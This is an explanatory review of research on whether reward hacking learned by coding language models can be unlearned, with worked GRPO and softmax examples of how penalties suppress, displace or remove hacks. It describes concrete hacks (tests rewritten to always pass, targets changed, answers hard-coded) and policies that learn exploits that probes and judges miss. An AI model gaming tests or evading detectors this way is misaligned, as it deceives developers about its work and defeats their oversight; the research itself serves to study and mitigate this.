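# Whether a reward-hacking habit can be unlearned after training on a proxy reward

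## Proxy rewards, reward hacking and three meanings of unlearning

Reward hacking, which many writers call "specification gaming", means earning a high score without doing the work the score was supposed to measure. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a scoring rule gives each of an AI system's responses a number (the reward) and an update makes high-reward responses more likely. Coding agents now in use often hack their rewards. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes agents that hard-code the answers to automated tests or tamper with the tests, sometimes against explicit instructions. Qi, Wright and colleagues, in *training a misaligned reward seeker*, write that the behaviour is "really hard to get rid of" once training includes very large amounts of reinforcement learning.

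A developer who finds a reward-hacking habit can keep training the system and lower the reward whenever the habit appears. Some researchers think this penalty removes the habit, while others think it only moves the system on to a different exploit. Others would rather go back to a checkpoint (a copy of the system's weights from earlier in training), or confine the habit to a part of the network that developers can later delete. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "unlearned", which covers several claims, some much stronger than others.

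### A coding model that can edit its own test

A language model might receive a programming problem and a file of tests, with permission to change both the test file and its own solution. The training program runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment of this kind from arithmetic puzzles.

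Researchers call the model a *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. The test result is the *proxy reward*, the score used in training, which only approximates what the designers want. The *true reward* scores what they actually want, which here is a function that works. The figures below are invented and describe a policy that faces hard problems.

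| Response | Proxy reward | True reward | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working function | 1 | 1 | 30% | 10% |
| Faulty function, test left alone | 0 | 0 | 65% | 0% |
| Test rewritten so that it always passes | 1 | 0 | 5% | 90% |

The average proxy reward climbs from 0.35 to 1.00 while the average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.10. The update reinforces a working function and a rewritten test equally, because both earn a proxy reward of 1. In most real training, the true reward is unavailable. Khalifa and colleagues have it because a program can check an arithmetic puzzle exactly, and they used it only for measurement, not for training. They count a response as a hack when its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

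Other definitions compare whole policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal one. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward, and shows that, across all policies that choose with some randomness, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, although a developer cannot use the theorem to predict whether a given training run will find the hack. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds the true reward of a base policy as a threshold. A policy π optimised for the proxy is reward hacking when its true reward falls below that threshold, or J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

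Counting reward hacking by response and counting it by policy can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems and rewrites 5% of tests before training, then solves 60% and rewrites 30% afterward. It hacks six times as often, but its true reward has doubled, so it is not reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. Counting by response is more useful for a question about habits, because a habit depends on how often something happens.

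A developer could respond to test rewriting by making the test file read-only. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the reward itself is flawed from cases in which the environment permits something it should not. Test rewriting belongs mostly to the second group, where the usual remedy is to fix the environment. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) deliberately gave their models write access to the tests, and they concede that restricting permissions is generally simpler than the intervention they propose. But closing a known loophole does not change the policy, and large training runs have loopholes that nobody has found yet.

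### Where in training a hack can enter

*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) describes the usual order of training. The model first learns to predict text (*pretraining*), then to imitate example responses (*supervised fine-tuning*), and finally learns from feedback, often by reinforcement learning. Only this last stage uses negative examples, which are responses marked as wrong or inferior. A penalty therefore comes late in training, although the model may have learned the hack at any stage.

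Training on text that only describes reward hacking can change how often a model hacks. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued training pretrained models on synthetic documents that portrayed Anthropic's Claude models as prone to reward hacking but did not demonstrate a hack. These documents raised a Claude Haiku model's rate of hacking on a set of machine-written tasks from 4.1% to 7.2%, while documents that portrayed Claude as never hacking lowered it to 2.9%. Rewriting of tests stayed very rare. After a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, the model trained on the first set of documents tried to rewrite tests in 0.09% of cases, against 0.02% for the comparison model. Hu and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and list the large volume of synthetic text as a limitation.

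Fine-tuning examples are a more direct route to reward hacking. Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and followed the common practice of keeping those that passed the tests. This filter checks the proxy, so hacks can pass it, and they made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples. These few hacks had a disproportionate effect. Only two of eight models learned to hack when the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly. After fine-tuning on the filtered examples, several of the others began hacking during reinforcement learning, and the hacking rate of one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rose from near zero to more than 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack, even after the same fine-tuning.

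The two models that hacked without any fine-tuning show that reinforcement learning alone can produce hacking. The models that needed the fine-tuning are more relevant to unlearning. They hardly hacked at all when reinforcement learning began, but something in the network already made the hack easy to learn, and counting hacks at that point would not have detected it.

### What "unlearned" can mean

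When a developer penalises test rewriting and then says the model has unlearned it, the weakest meaning of that claim is that the behaviour has become rare on the kinds of problems and prompts used in training. To check this, the developer samples many responses under training conditions and counts the hacks with a method other than the detector that triggered the penalty, since that detector would miss the same hacks it missed in training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a policy with a detector that recognised only one form of test tampering. The policy stopped using that form altogether, but on about 26% of attempts it deleted a constraint from the test instead, which the detector missed.

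The count also has to cover many attempts and be taken at the right time. A habit that occurs in 0.09% of attempts, the rate of attempted test rewriting in Hu and colleagues' experiment, has a 64% chance of not appearing once in 500 attempts. In Wu and Tang's experiment, two small models often tried to rewrite the tests at first, but most attempts failed because the models' own solutions could not pass the rewritten tests either. The attempts became rare between roughly steps 10 and 25 of training, then returned with tests that only printed a line and so could not fail. A count at step 20 would have found the habit rare, though nobody had removed it. The experiment involved no penalty, but a count taken after a penalty could mislead in the same way.

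A stronger claim is that the behaviour is rare elsewhere too. To show this, the developer needs to test the model on tasks and prompts unlike those of training, with no penalty in force and a real opportunity to cheat. Wu and Tang gave models write access to the tests when measuring hacking, but not when measuring coding ability. If the tests had been locked throughout, every policy would have scored zero for hacking. Khalifa and colleagues count hacks only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that fails everything would otherwise look perfectly honest. Testing on new tasks is important because the habit does spread. After Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on the arithmetic puzzles with no penalty, its hack rate on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, was 0.38, compared with 0.03 for the original model. On these problems it hacked in a different way, by writing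 code that returned fixed answers to suit the visible tests.

The most demanding claim is that the corrected model would relearn the hack no faster than a model that never had it. Sampling from the corrected model cannot establish this, because samples show only its present output. The experimenter has to reward the exploit again, without a penalty, and compare how many training steps the corrected model and a control without the habit take to reach the same rate of hacking. The control will often learn the hack too, so the relevant result is the difference between the two step counts.

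The clearest evidence that a model can behave as if it has unlearned something, yet still relearn it easily, comes from work on capabilities rather than reward hacking. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the control's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on text in both languages. Yet when they trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A model with random initial weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the control, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what its original weights still held.

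Forgotten material does not always come back quickly. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators trained to forget a class of picture with controls retrained from scratch without that class, measuring how much of the class each recovered under relearning. All the unlearned models recovered less than the control on handwritten digits, but all recovered more on photographs of faces. The paper does not report this comparison for the much larger ImageNet collection because training a control from scratch would have been too expensive. This expense is one reason claims about relearning so often go unchecked.

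Hu and colleagues' closest evidence on reward hacking comes from a side experiment. After further fine-tuning had reduced their models' reward-seeking (acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards) to very low levels, they trained the models in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. All the models hacked more, and those that had earlier been trained on the pro-hacking documents showed substantially more reward-seeking than the rest.

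Unlearning a reward-hacking habit can mean three things. *Suppression* means that the habit is rare under training conditions, but the network still contains what produces it. *Displacement* means that another exploit that still earns reward has replaced it. *Removal* requires both that the habit be absent in new conditions and that the model relearn it no more easily than a model that never had it would learn it.

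### Early penalty and late correction

A *penalty* is a reduction in reward for responses that a *detector* flags as hacks. The detector may be a fixed rule, a classifier or another language model. Some machine-learning papers call training on penalties "negative reinforcement", but in psychology that phrase means that a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant, as when a driver learns to fasten the seat belt because the chime then stops. IUPAC's *reinforcement*, a glossary entry from the international chemistry union, defines "punishment" as the use of stimuli that make a behaviour less likely. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* also criticises some animal trainers for confusing negative reinforcement with punishment. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) lower the probability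 of wrong answers by giving them a reward of −1, which a psychologist would call punishment.

An *early penalty* applies while the habit is still rare or forming. A *late correction*, whether a penalty or a repaired reward, begins after the habit has become common. No agreed threshold separates the two, and a low starting rate of hacking may not last long. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when hacking will come to dominate a training run, warns that a policy that hacks little at first may discover the exploit and amplify it rapidly. Most published experiments test early penalties. When the penalty began, Ward and colleagues' policy hacked on 4.7% of attempts, and Khalifa and colleagues' policy hacked on almost none.

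Success with an early penalty does not show that a late correction would work. One reason is that an early penalty may only prevent the habit from forming. If the policy never comes to depend on the exploit, there is little to unlearn, and finding no reward hacking at the end of training is evidence about how habits form.

The penalty also provides less training signal when most responses are hacks. Ward, Khalifa, Wu and their respective colleagues all use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model produces a group of responses, and the update depends on each response's advantage, A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is the response's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group has eight responses and each independently has a 95% chance of being a hack, about 66% of groups contain only hacks. If all eight receive the same penalised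 reward, every r equals μ, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the penalty on that prompt. At a hack rate of 5%, about 66% of groups contain no hacks, but the policy can still learn from the honest successes and failures in those groups.

A model may also get worse at solving problems honestly while it is learning to hack. Khalifa and colleagues saw true reward fall in some models as hacking took over, so by the time training is corrected, a model can be solving fewer problems than it did before. Zhu and colleagues found, on mathematics problems, that repeatedly rewarding the same successful responses narrows the range of what a model produces. Rewarding hacks seems likely to do the same, though their experiments did not include any. Wu and Tang's results suggest why this would matter, because one of their models never went back to rewriting tests when they gave it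 easier problems, so that honest solutions earned reward often enough.

Late correction could still work, since a common habit gives the detector many examples, while a rare one may go unsampled for many steps. Even if an early penalty drives a policy from one exploit to another while both are still rare, a policy with one deeply settled exploit may not make the same move.

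## What a penalty does to a policy's choices

A penalty changes how often a policy produces each possible response. The probabilities must add up to one, so when a penalty makes a hack less likely, other responses become more likely by the same total amount. Which responses gain depends on what the detector flags and how likely each response was beforehand.

### The push on each response

Consider a policy that picks one of a few complete responses to a single prompt. The network gives each response i a number z_i, its *logit*, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

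p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum in the denominator covers every response. Training aims to raise the average reward, J = Σ_j p_j r_j, where r_j is the reward for response j. A policy-gradient method does this by moving each logit in proportion to the derivative of J with respect to that logit. Raising z_i increases p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j at the rate p_i p_j. Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

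∂J/∂z_i = p_i(r_i − J)

This is the expected push on response i. The factor p_i is how often the policy produces the response, and r_i − J is how far its reward is above or below the current average. A positive push raises the logit, a negative one lowers it, and the pushes always sum to zero. In real training, the program estimates these pushes from sampled responses. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the update behind most current methods as the average of A · ∇log π(y|x), where y is a sampled response to prompt x, π(y|x) is its probability and A is its advantage. With A = r − J, that average reduces to the formula above.

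Suppose a policy has learned a dominant hack, A, and occasionally uses a second, B. The probabilities in the table are invented. In the first case, the detector flags only A, so B still earns the full reward. In the second, it flags both.

| Response | Probability | Reward, only A flagged | Push | Reward, both flagged | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack A | 0.90 | −1 | −0.171 | −1 | −0.081 |
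| Hack B | 0.05 | +1 | +0.0905 | −1 | −0.0045 |
| Honest solution | 0.04 | +1 | +0.0724 | +1 | +0.0764 |
| Failure | 0.01 | 0 | +0.0081 | 0 | +0.0091 |

When only A is flagged, the average reward is −0.90 + 0.05 + 0.04 = −0.81. Hack B and the honest solution both earn 1.81 more than that average, and training reinforces B more only because the policy already produces it slightly more often. Even the failure becomes more likely, because its reward of 0 is above average.

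The small difference between hack B and the honest solution grows as training continues. If training repeats this expected update in very small steps until hack A has fallen to 1%, hack B ends up at about 85% and the honest solution at about 13%. If the honest solution had started at 0.05 and hack B at 0.04, the honest solution would have finished ahead. With both hacks flagged, the average reward is −0.91, and the honest solution reaches about 98% by the time hack A has fallen to 1%. The first push on the honest solution is nearly the same whether only hack A is flagged (0.0724) or both hacks are (0.0764), so a developer who looked only at the early growth of honest solutions could not tell the two cases apart.

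A real language model builds a response from tokens (words or parts of words), with a softmax at every token, rather than having a separate logit for each whole response. All of its responses also share the same weights. The four-way choice still shows which way a penalty pushes a policy. Later sections cover how often experiments have found this kind of displacement.

### Why the penalty weakens

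Take a policy with only two possible responses, a hack that earns −1 and an honest solution that earns +1. If the hack has probability p, the push on it simplifies to −2p(1 − p). This is strongest at p = 0.5, where it equals −0.5. It is −0.18 at 0.9, −0.02 at 0.99 and −0.002 at 0.001. The penalty is weak when the hack is very common, because the hack's reward is then close to the average, and when it is very rare, because the policy hardly ever produces it.

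The penalty weakens as the hack becomes rare, so the habit declines more and more slowly. At a fixed learning rate, reducing the hack from 1% to 0.1% takes almost ten times as many expected updates as reducing it from 10% to 1%. Sampling also makes the signal intermittent. When the hack has a probability of 0.001, about 94% of batches of 64 samples contain no instance of it (0.999^64 ≈ 0.94), so the detector has nothing to penalise in those batches.

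Zhu and colleagues found the same factor, p(1 − p), at the level of single tokens, and they consider it an advantage. A wrong answer in mathematics contains many tokens that rightly have a probability near 1, such as ordinary grammar, and the small factor keeps a penalty from damaging them. They also think it helps that updates stop once the model no longer makes an error, because this limits overfitting. Both properties are less helpful when the near-certain behaviour is the hack itself. The small factor weakens the penalty's effect on the hack at the start of a late correction, and later the updates shrink while some of the habit remains.

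### Groups in which every response is a hack

GRPO replaces r − J with the group-relative advantage, (r − μ)/σ, which is zero for every response in a group of eight hacks that all receive the same penalty. At a hack probability of 0.90, all eight responses are hacks in 43% of groups (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43), and at 0.99, in 92%. A harsher penalty does not help, because the advantage is still zero if all eight rewards are −100 instead of −1.

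The remaining groups can provide a strong training signal. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) derives the advantages when only two reward values are possible. If a fraction q of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each failure has −√(q/(1 − q)). With one honest solution and seven penalised hacks, the honest solution gets +2.65 and each hack gets −0.38. Dividing by σ gives a rare success much more weight, which partly makes up for the weak push away from a dominant hack. The size of the penalty cancels here too, since the advantages depend only on q.

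The same weighting helps an undetected exploit. With the probabilities in the table, 72% of groups of eight contain no honest solution. About 25% contain hack B but no honest solution, compared with 19% that contain an honest solution but no hack B. When a group contains B but no honest solution, only B earns the full reward, and GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would honest work.

Some researchers have modified GRPO so that groups of uniformly bad responses still affect training, though they designed these changes for wrong answers, not hacks. *Know What You Know* (2026) assigns every response in such a group a base advantage of −1, then scales it by a measure of the model's uncertainty. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) makes the penalty depend on the model's confidence. Its reward for a wrong response is −(1/L) · c/(γ − c), where L is the response's length in tokens, c is the geometric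 mean of its token probabilities and γ is a tunable constant. With γ = 1, a response with c = 0.9 receives nine times the penalty of an equally long one with c = 0.5. Such a rule would penalize a settled hack most, which makes it a promising candidate for late correction. But a group that contains only hacks provides no example of what should replace them, so the outcome depends on which other responses are already most likely under the policy.

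### A reference policy that already hacks

Many training runs subtract a penalty, β · KL(π‖π_ref), from the objective to keep the policy close to a fixed *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood when that stage of training began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers use the penalty to prevent training from damaging a model's general abilities. But if a correction late in training uses the hacking policy as its reference, the penalty also discourages unlearning the hack.

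The best achievable compromise between reward and the KL term gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(i) · exp(r_i/β). Take the policy in the table as the reference and assume that the detector flags both hacks. With β = 1, even unlimited training leaves hack A at about 71% and the honest solution at 23%. With β = 0.5 the figures are 28% and 68%, and with β = 0.1 the hack practically disappears. (GRPO rescales rewards, so the same values of β would give different figures there.)

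The size of this effect in practice depends on β. Zhu and colleagues argue that it is often negligible in training for reasoning, where developers make the coefficient very small or drop the KL term. They used 0.001 for GRPO. The term has more influence in the all-hack groups described above, because the advantages are zero and only the KL term is left in the update. Once the policy has begun to move away from the hack, updates from those groups pull it back. A developer can avoid the problem by removing the term or using a reference policy from before the habit formed.

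### Training on penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence on where the lost probability goes. They trained two language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 mathematics problems and sampled eight responses to each problem. A checker gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. One version of the training updated the model only on right answers and another only on wrong ones, so the second never reinforced a correct response. This required switching off reward normalisation, because normalising a batch in which every reward is −1 would produce no update.

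Pass@k is the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the following Pass@k results.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

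Only penalizing wrong answers produced almost all of GRPO's improvement in single-attempt accuracy on the MATH test set. It also preserved the variety of the model's answers, as the results for 256 attempts show, whereas training only on right answers reduced it. The AIME differences at 256 attempts amount to only one to three of the competition's 30 problems. With Qwen3-4B, penalizing wrong answers raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the model reaches in its "thinking" mode, while training on right answers brought no improvement.

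Zhu and colleagues' explanation also uses the softmax. When the trainer penalises a sampled token with probability p, the token's logit falls in proportion to p(1 − p). The logit of every other token v rises in proportion to p · p_v, so alternatives that were already more likely gain more. The formula p_i(r_i − J) gives the same result if the penalised option has a reward of −1 and every other option has 0. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the penalty refines what the model already knows rather than teaching it new behaviour.

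This helps in mathematics because an untrained model that solves 63% of problems at the first attempt often has a correct step as its next choice. A policy with a settled hack may not have honest work as its next choice. In the earlier example, if the trainer penalises hack A and reinforces nothing, the pushes are +0.045 on hack B, +0.036 on the honest solution and +0.009 on failure. The favourable result for mathematics should carry over to hacking when the policy's second choice is honest work, but there is no reason to expect it when the second choice is another exploit.

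Setlur and colleagues found a related benefit when they compared ordinary GRPO with a version that discarded the updates from failed responses, on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. The model trained with those updates produced longer responses, checked its work more often and tried more distinct solutions to the puzzles, while discarding them concentrated the model's next-token probabilities on a few choices. A policy that explores more widely has a better chance of finding an honest solution it had stopped producing, but also of finding exploits that the detector does not recognise.

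Penalties alone do not seem stable enough for a long correction. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they only penalized wrong answers for hundreds of steps, but not when they also rewarded right answers at a tenth of the weight. They mainly tested Qwen models, which were already strong in mathematics. Their results suggest that a developer correcting a hack should keep rewarding honest successes alongside the penalty, provided that the policy still produces some.

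### When penalties make correct responses less likely

In other experiments, penalties reduced the probability of responses that nobody wanted to discourage. One cause is the softmax itself. Suppose nobody has detected either hack in the example policy, and the trainer makes just one update, with a step size of 0.1, to penalise a single sampled failure. The probability of the failure drops from 1.0% to 0.84%, but the honest solution also drops from 4.0% to 3.7%, and hack B from 5.0% to 4.6%. Hack A rises from 90.0% to 90.8%, and most of that gain comes from the honest solution and hack B, which nobody penalised.

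Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, prove for a simple classifier that penalising one option lowers its probability and raises that of whichever other option was most likely. They also find that unlikely options tend to lose probability, and they call this pattern the *squeezing effect*. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, traces the effect to the softmax denominator. Raising the largest logit increases the denominator more than raising any other logit by the same amount, so it efficiently shrinks the penalised option's probability, but it shrinks the remaining options' probabilities too. The effect is worst when the penalised option was already unlikely.

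Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of responses by raising the preferred one relative to the rejected one. They used 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets and models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During training, the preferred and rejected responses both became less likely, as did almost every other response they tracked. The exception was the sequence formed by taking the most probable token at each position, whose log-probability rose in one run from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. They reduced the effect by first training the model to imitate the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that the later penalty did not apply to unlikely text. After four passes of DPO, a ChatGPT judge preferred this model to one trained the usual way in 69% of comparisons, and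 a Claude judge did in 60%.

How far this applies to a hack depends on when the penalty comes and where the penalised examples come from. A late correction that samples from the current policy penalises its most likely response, so the severe form of squeezing should not arise at first. The second most likely response still gains probability, and in the example that is hack B. If a developer penalises a stored collection of old hacks after the policy has largely stopped producing them, the conditions are close to those of the DPO experiments. Probability then moves towards whichever response is most likely by that time, whether it is good or bad.

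Another cause is similarity between good and bad responses. Deng and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of a set of mathematics problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they restored the original weights, made one GRPO update and measured how the log-probability of the right answers changed. It hardly rose for some problems and fell for others, even though the update was meant to reinforce those answers. They called this *lazy likelihood displacement*. When they discarded the negative part of the update, the log-probability of the right answers rose much more on most of the affected problems.

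The wrong responses behind the effect were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token of a failed response equally, including those in correct steps, many of which also appear in right answers. A hacking response can also contain correct steps. For example, a model might write most of a working function, fail to fix the last error and then edit the test. Penalising the whole response would discourage the honest programming as well as the edit. Deng and colleagues reduced the penalty on the tokens where it did the most harm to right answers, which raised one model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.1% to 41.9%. Removing all penalties lowered it to 39.8%, so the negative updates were still useful overall.

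Longer tasks can make the problem much worse. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine. Between about steps 60 and 120, the probability of correct responses fell slowly while the reward kept rising. The probability then dropped sharply, declining for more than half of the sampled questions after a single update, and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response, and the penalty applied to that search too. Coding agents also work through many steps before they succeed or cheat, so they may face the same risk, and a rising reward would not rule it out.

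Similarity can also help a penalty by spreading it to variants of the same hack. *ANCORA* (2026) argues that GRPO concentrates its negative updates on the few bad outputs in the sample, so the policy gradually learns to avoid those outputs rather than the whole class they belong to. That argument compares weights on individual outputs. In the DPO experiments, where similar outputs share a network, paraphrases of a rejected response also became less likely. They fell more slowly than the response itself, and almost everything was declining in that setting, but they fell faster than paraphrases of the preferred response, which suggests that part of the penalty carried over. A detector that catches one wording of a test edit may therefore discourage close variants, with less effect on exploits that look quite different.

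In the worst cases, the probability moves to harmful responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that DPO could move probability from preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning, and that training a model to refuse unsafe requests could therefore make it less likely to refuse. This happened when the network's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses were similar. Filtering out the most similar pairs prevented it.

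These results are compatible with the success of penalties in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, partly because those experiments measured pass@k, which counts any correct answer, while displacement studies track the probability of particular correct answers. *F-GRPO* (2026) shows mathematically that an update can raise the total probability of correct answers while lowering the probability of those that were not sampled. The difference matters more for a policy with a settled hack, which may produce an honest solution in only 4% of its responses. A group of eight responses will then usually contain no honest solutions, and whether the penalty raises or lowers their probability depends on which other responses the policy is likely to produce.

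## The case that penalties remove the habit

A policy hacks because hacking has been rewarded, and the optimistic view of penalties is that nothing else sustains the habit. If a detector makes hacking earn less reward than doing the task as intended, each update should make the hack less likely, as long as the policy still sometimes tries something else.

The earlier example of a policy with two responses supports this. The expected update lowers the probability of the penalised hack whenever that probability is between 0 and 1, so the habit cannot settle at any level in between. On this reasoning, late correction should be possible but slow, because a dominant hack takes longer to reduce. If training repeats the expected update in very small steps, bringing the hack down to 50% takes about eight times as many updates from 99% as from 90%, and about 76 times as many from 99.9%.

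The argument assumes that honest work really does pay better once the penalty is in force, which depends on both the detector and the policy's ability. Suppose that a success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and an undetected hack always earns 1. Let s be the share of honest attempts that succeed, h the share of hacks the detector catches, f the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags, and w the size of the penalty. A hack then earns 1 − wh on average and an honest attempt earns s − wf, so honest work pays better when

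w(h − f) > 1 − s

With a perfect detector and a penalty equal to the full reward, honest attempts earn more reward than hacking on average as long as the policy can solve some of its problems. With the same penalty but a detector that catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, the policy must solve more than 30% of its problems. Because this condition concerns averages, hacking can still earn more on the hardest problems even when it earns less overall.

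### Penalties in Countdown-Code

Each puzzle in Countdown-Code, the environment that Khalifa and colleagues built, gives the model a few numbers and a target to reach by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using every number exactly once. The model receives two Python files. `solution.py` holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and `test.py` holds a function that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both, so it can cheat in either file. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one trained model rewrote the checking function to always return True. Another changed the target to 175, which it had managed to reach.

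The two rewards are

R_proxy = 1 if the returned test accepts the returned solution, and 0 otherwise

R_true = 1 if the answer equals the original target and uses each original number once, and 0 otherwise

For the mitigation experiment, Khalifa and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that hacked most after fine-tuning on data that contained a few hacks. They subtracted a penalty p from the reward for hacks:

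R = 1 if R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 1

R = 1 − p if R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0

R = 0 if R_proxy = 0

The researchers tried penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. They also tried instructing the model not to touch the test, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model to use the loophole during training and dropping that instruction afterwards. In a further run, they removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning began.

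| Measure | Hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 96% in the final evaluation | Falls as hacking spreads |
| Penalty of 0.25 to 0.75 | Below 20%, with larger penalties working better | Recovers and keeps rising |
| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% with the instruction, almost none without it | Falls early, then partly recovers |
| Mild instruction not to edit the test | Below 20% | Settles near 0.40 |
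| Strict instruction not to edit the test | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
| Hacks removed from fine-tuning data | Near zero throughout | About 0.78, the highest |

Penalties were the only measure applied during reinforcement learning that suppressed hacking and let the model keep getting better at the puzzles. Filtering the data did best on both counts, but it prevented the habit from forming, so it provides little evidence about unlearning.

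The penalties worked even though they were mild. A penalised hack still received a reward between 0.25 and 0.75, more than an honest failure. Because the detector was perfect, the condition above reduces to p > 1 − s, so with a penalty of 0.25, honest attempts earn more reward on average only if more than 75% of them succeed. GRPO weakens the penalty further. When a group contains hacks and failures but no honest solution, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the penalty entirely (leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting). The penalty can therefore only work in groups where the model has also solved the puzzle honestly.

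The penalty was probably enough because it came early, so honest solving could improve before the exploit spread. If a model already rewrote most tests, far fewer groups would contain an honest solution, and the same formula might well fail.

The penalty also reduced cheating on problems outside the training set. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval and on LeetCodeDataset, a harder collection of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, they measured the share that another language model judged to be cheating. As the penalty rose, this share dropped on both collections. On HumanEval it went from 0.38 down to 0.15, and on LeetCodeDataset from 0.14 down to 0.03. The models usually cheated on these problems by hard-coding answers rather than rewriting tests, so penalising one exploit on arithmetic puzzles reduced a different exploit on programming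 problems. That is hard to explain if the penalty taught the model only not to edit one file.

The HumanEval rate was still five times the original model's 0.03. The comparison is also between models trained with and without a penalty, so the lower rate may mean that the penalised model learned less cheating in the first place. Showing unlearning would require measuring one model's transfer to HumanEval before and after a correction. The judge also adds some noise, because its chance-corrected agreement with human labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

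### When the detector makes mistakes

Hacks in Countdown-Code are easy to detect. Each one changes one of the two files in a forbidden way, and Khalifa and colleagues point out that a program could catch it by comparing the files before and after, without knowing the right answer. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied detectors that make mistakes. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems with a prompt that mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will check the solution. If the model defines a function with that name, its version replaces the real one. A solution that passes earns 3 points, and any code that compiles earns another 0.5. They ran each condition with ten random seeds and counted a run as hacked if hacks came to outnumber correct responses, or if the model largely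 stopped giving correct responses. With no intervention, all ten runs counted as hacked.

To isolate the effect of accuracy, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time by randomly flipping some perfect labels. More accurate detectors led to less hacking and better programming. The average rewards explain much of this. With a 90% detector and a penalty of 3 points, a hack earns 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time, about the rate when hacking usually takes off, earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. With a 70% detector, the hack earns 1.4 and the honest attempt 0.65, so hacking earns more despite the penalty. Even with the 90% detector, the two earn the same when the policy solves 20% of the problems, which was roughly the rate at the start of training.

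Realistic detectors did worse. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, trained on general examples of deception. On coding responses it caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. The other was a large language model judge given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention this loophole. Most runs still hacked with either detector. Programming ability ended slightly below the untrained model's with the probe and slightly above it with the judge. Both results were far below what training achieved when the loophole was closed. The probe's error rates alone make hacking likely, since its penalty still leaves hacking with a higher average reward than honest work that succeeds 35% of the time. But both detectors also did worse than simulated ones of similar or lower accuracy, because the policies learned to write hacks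 that the detectors missed.

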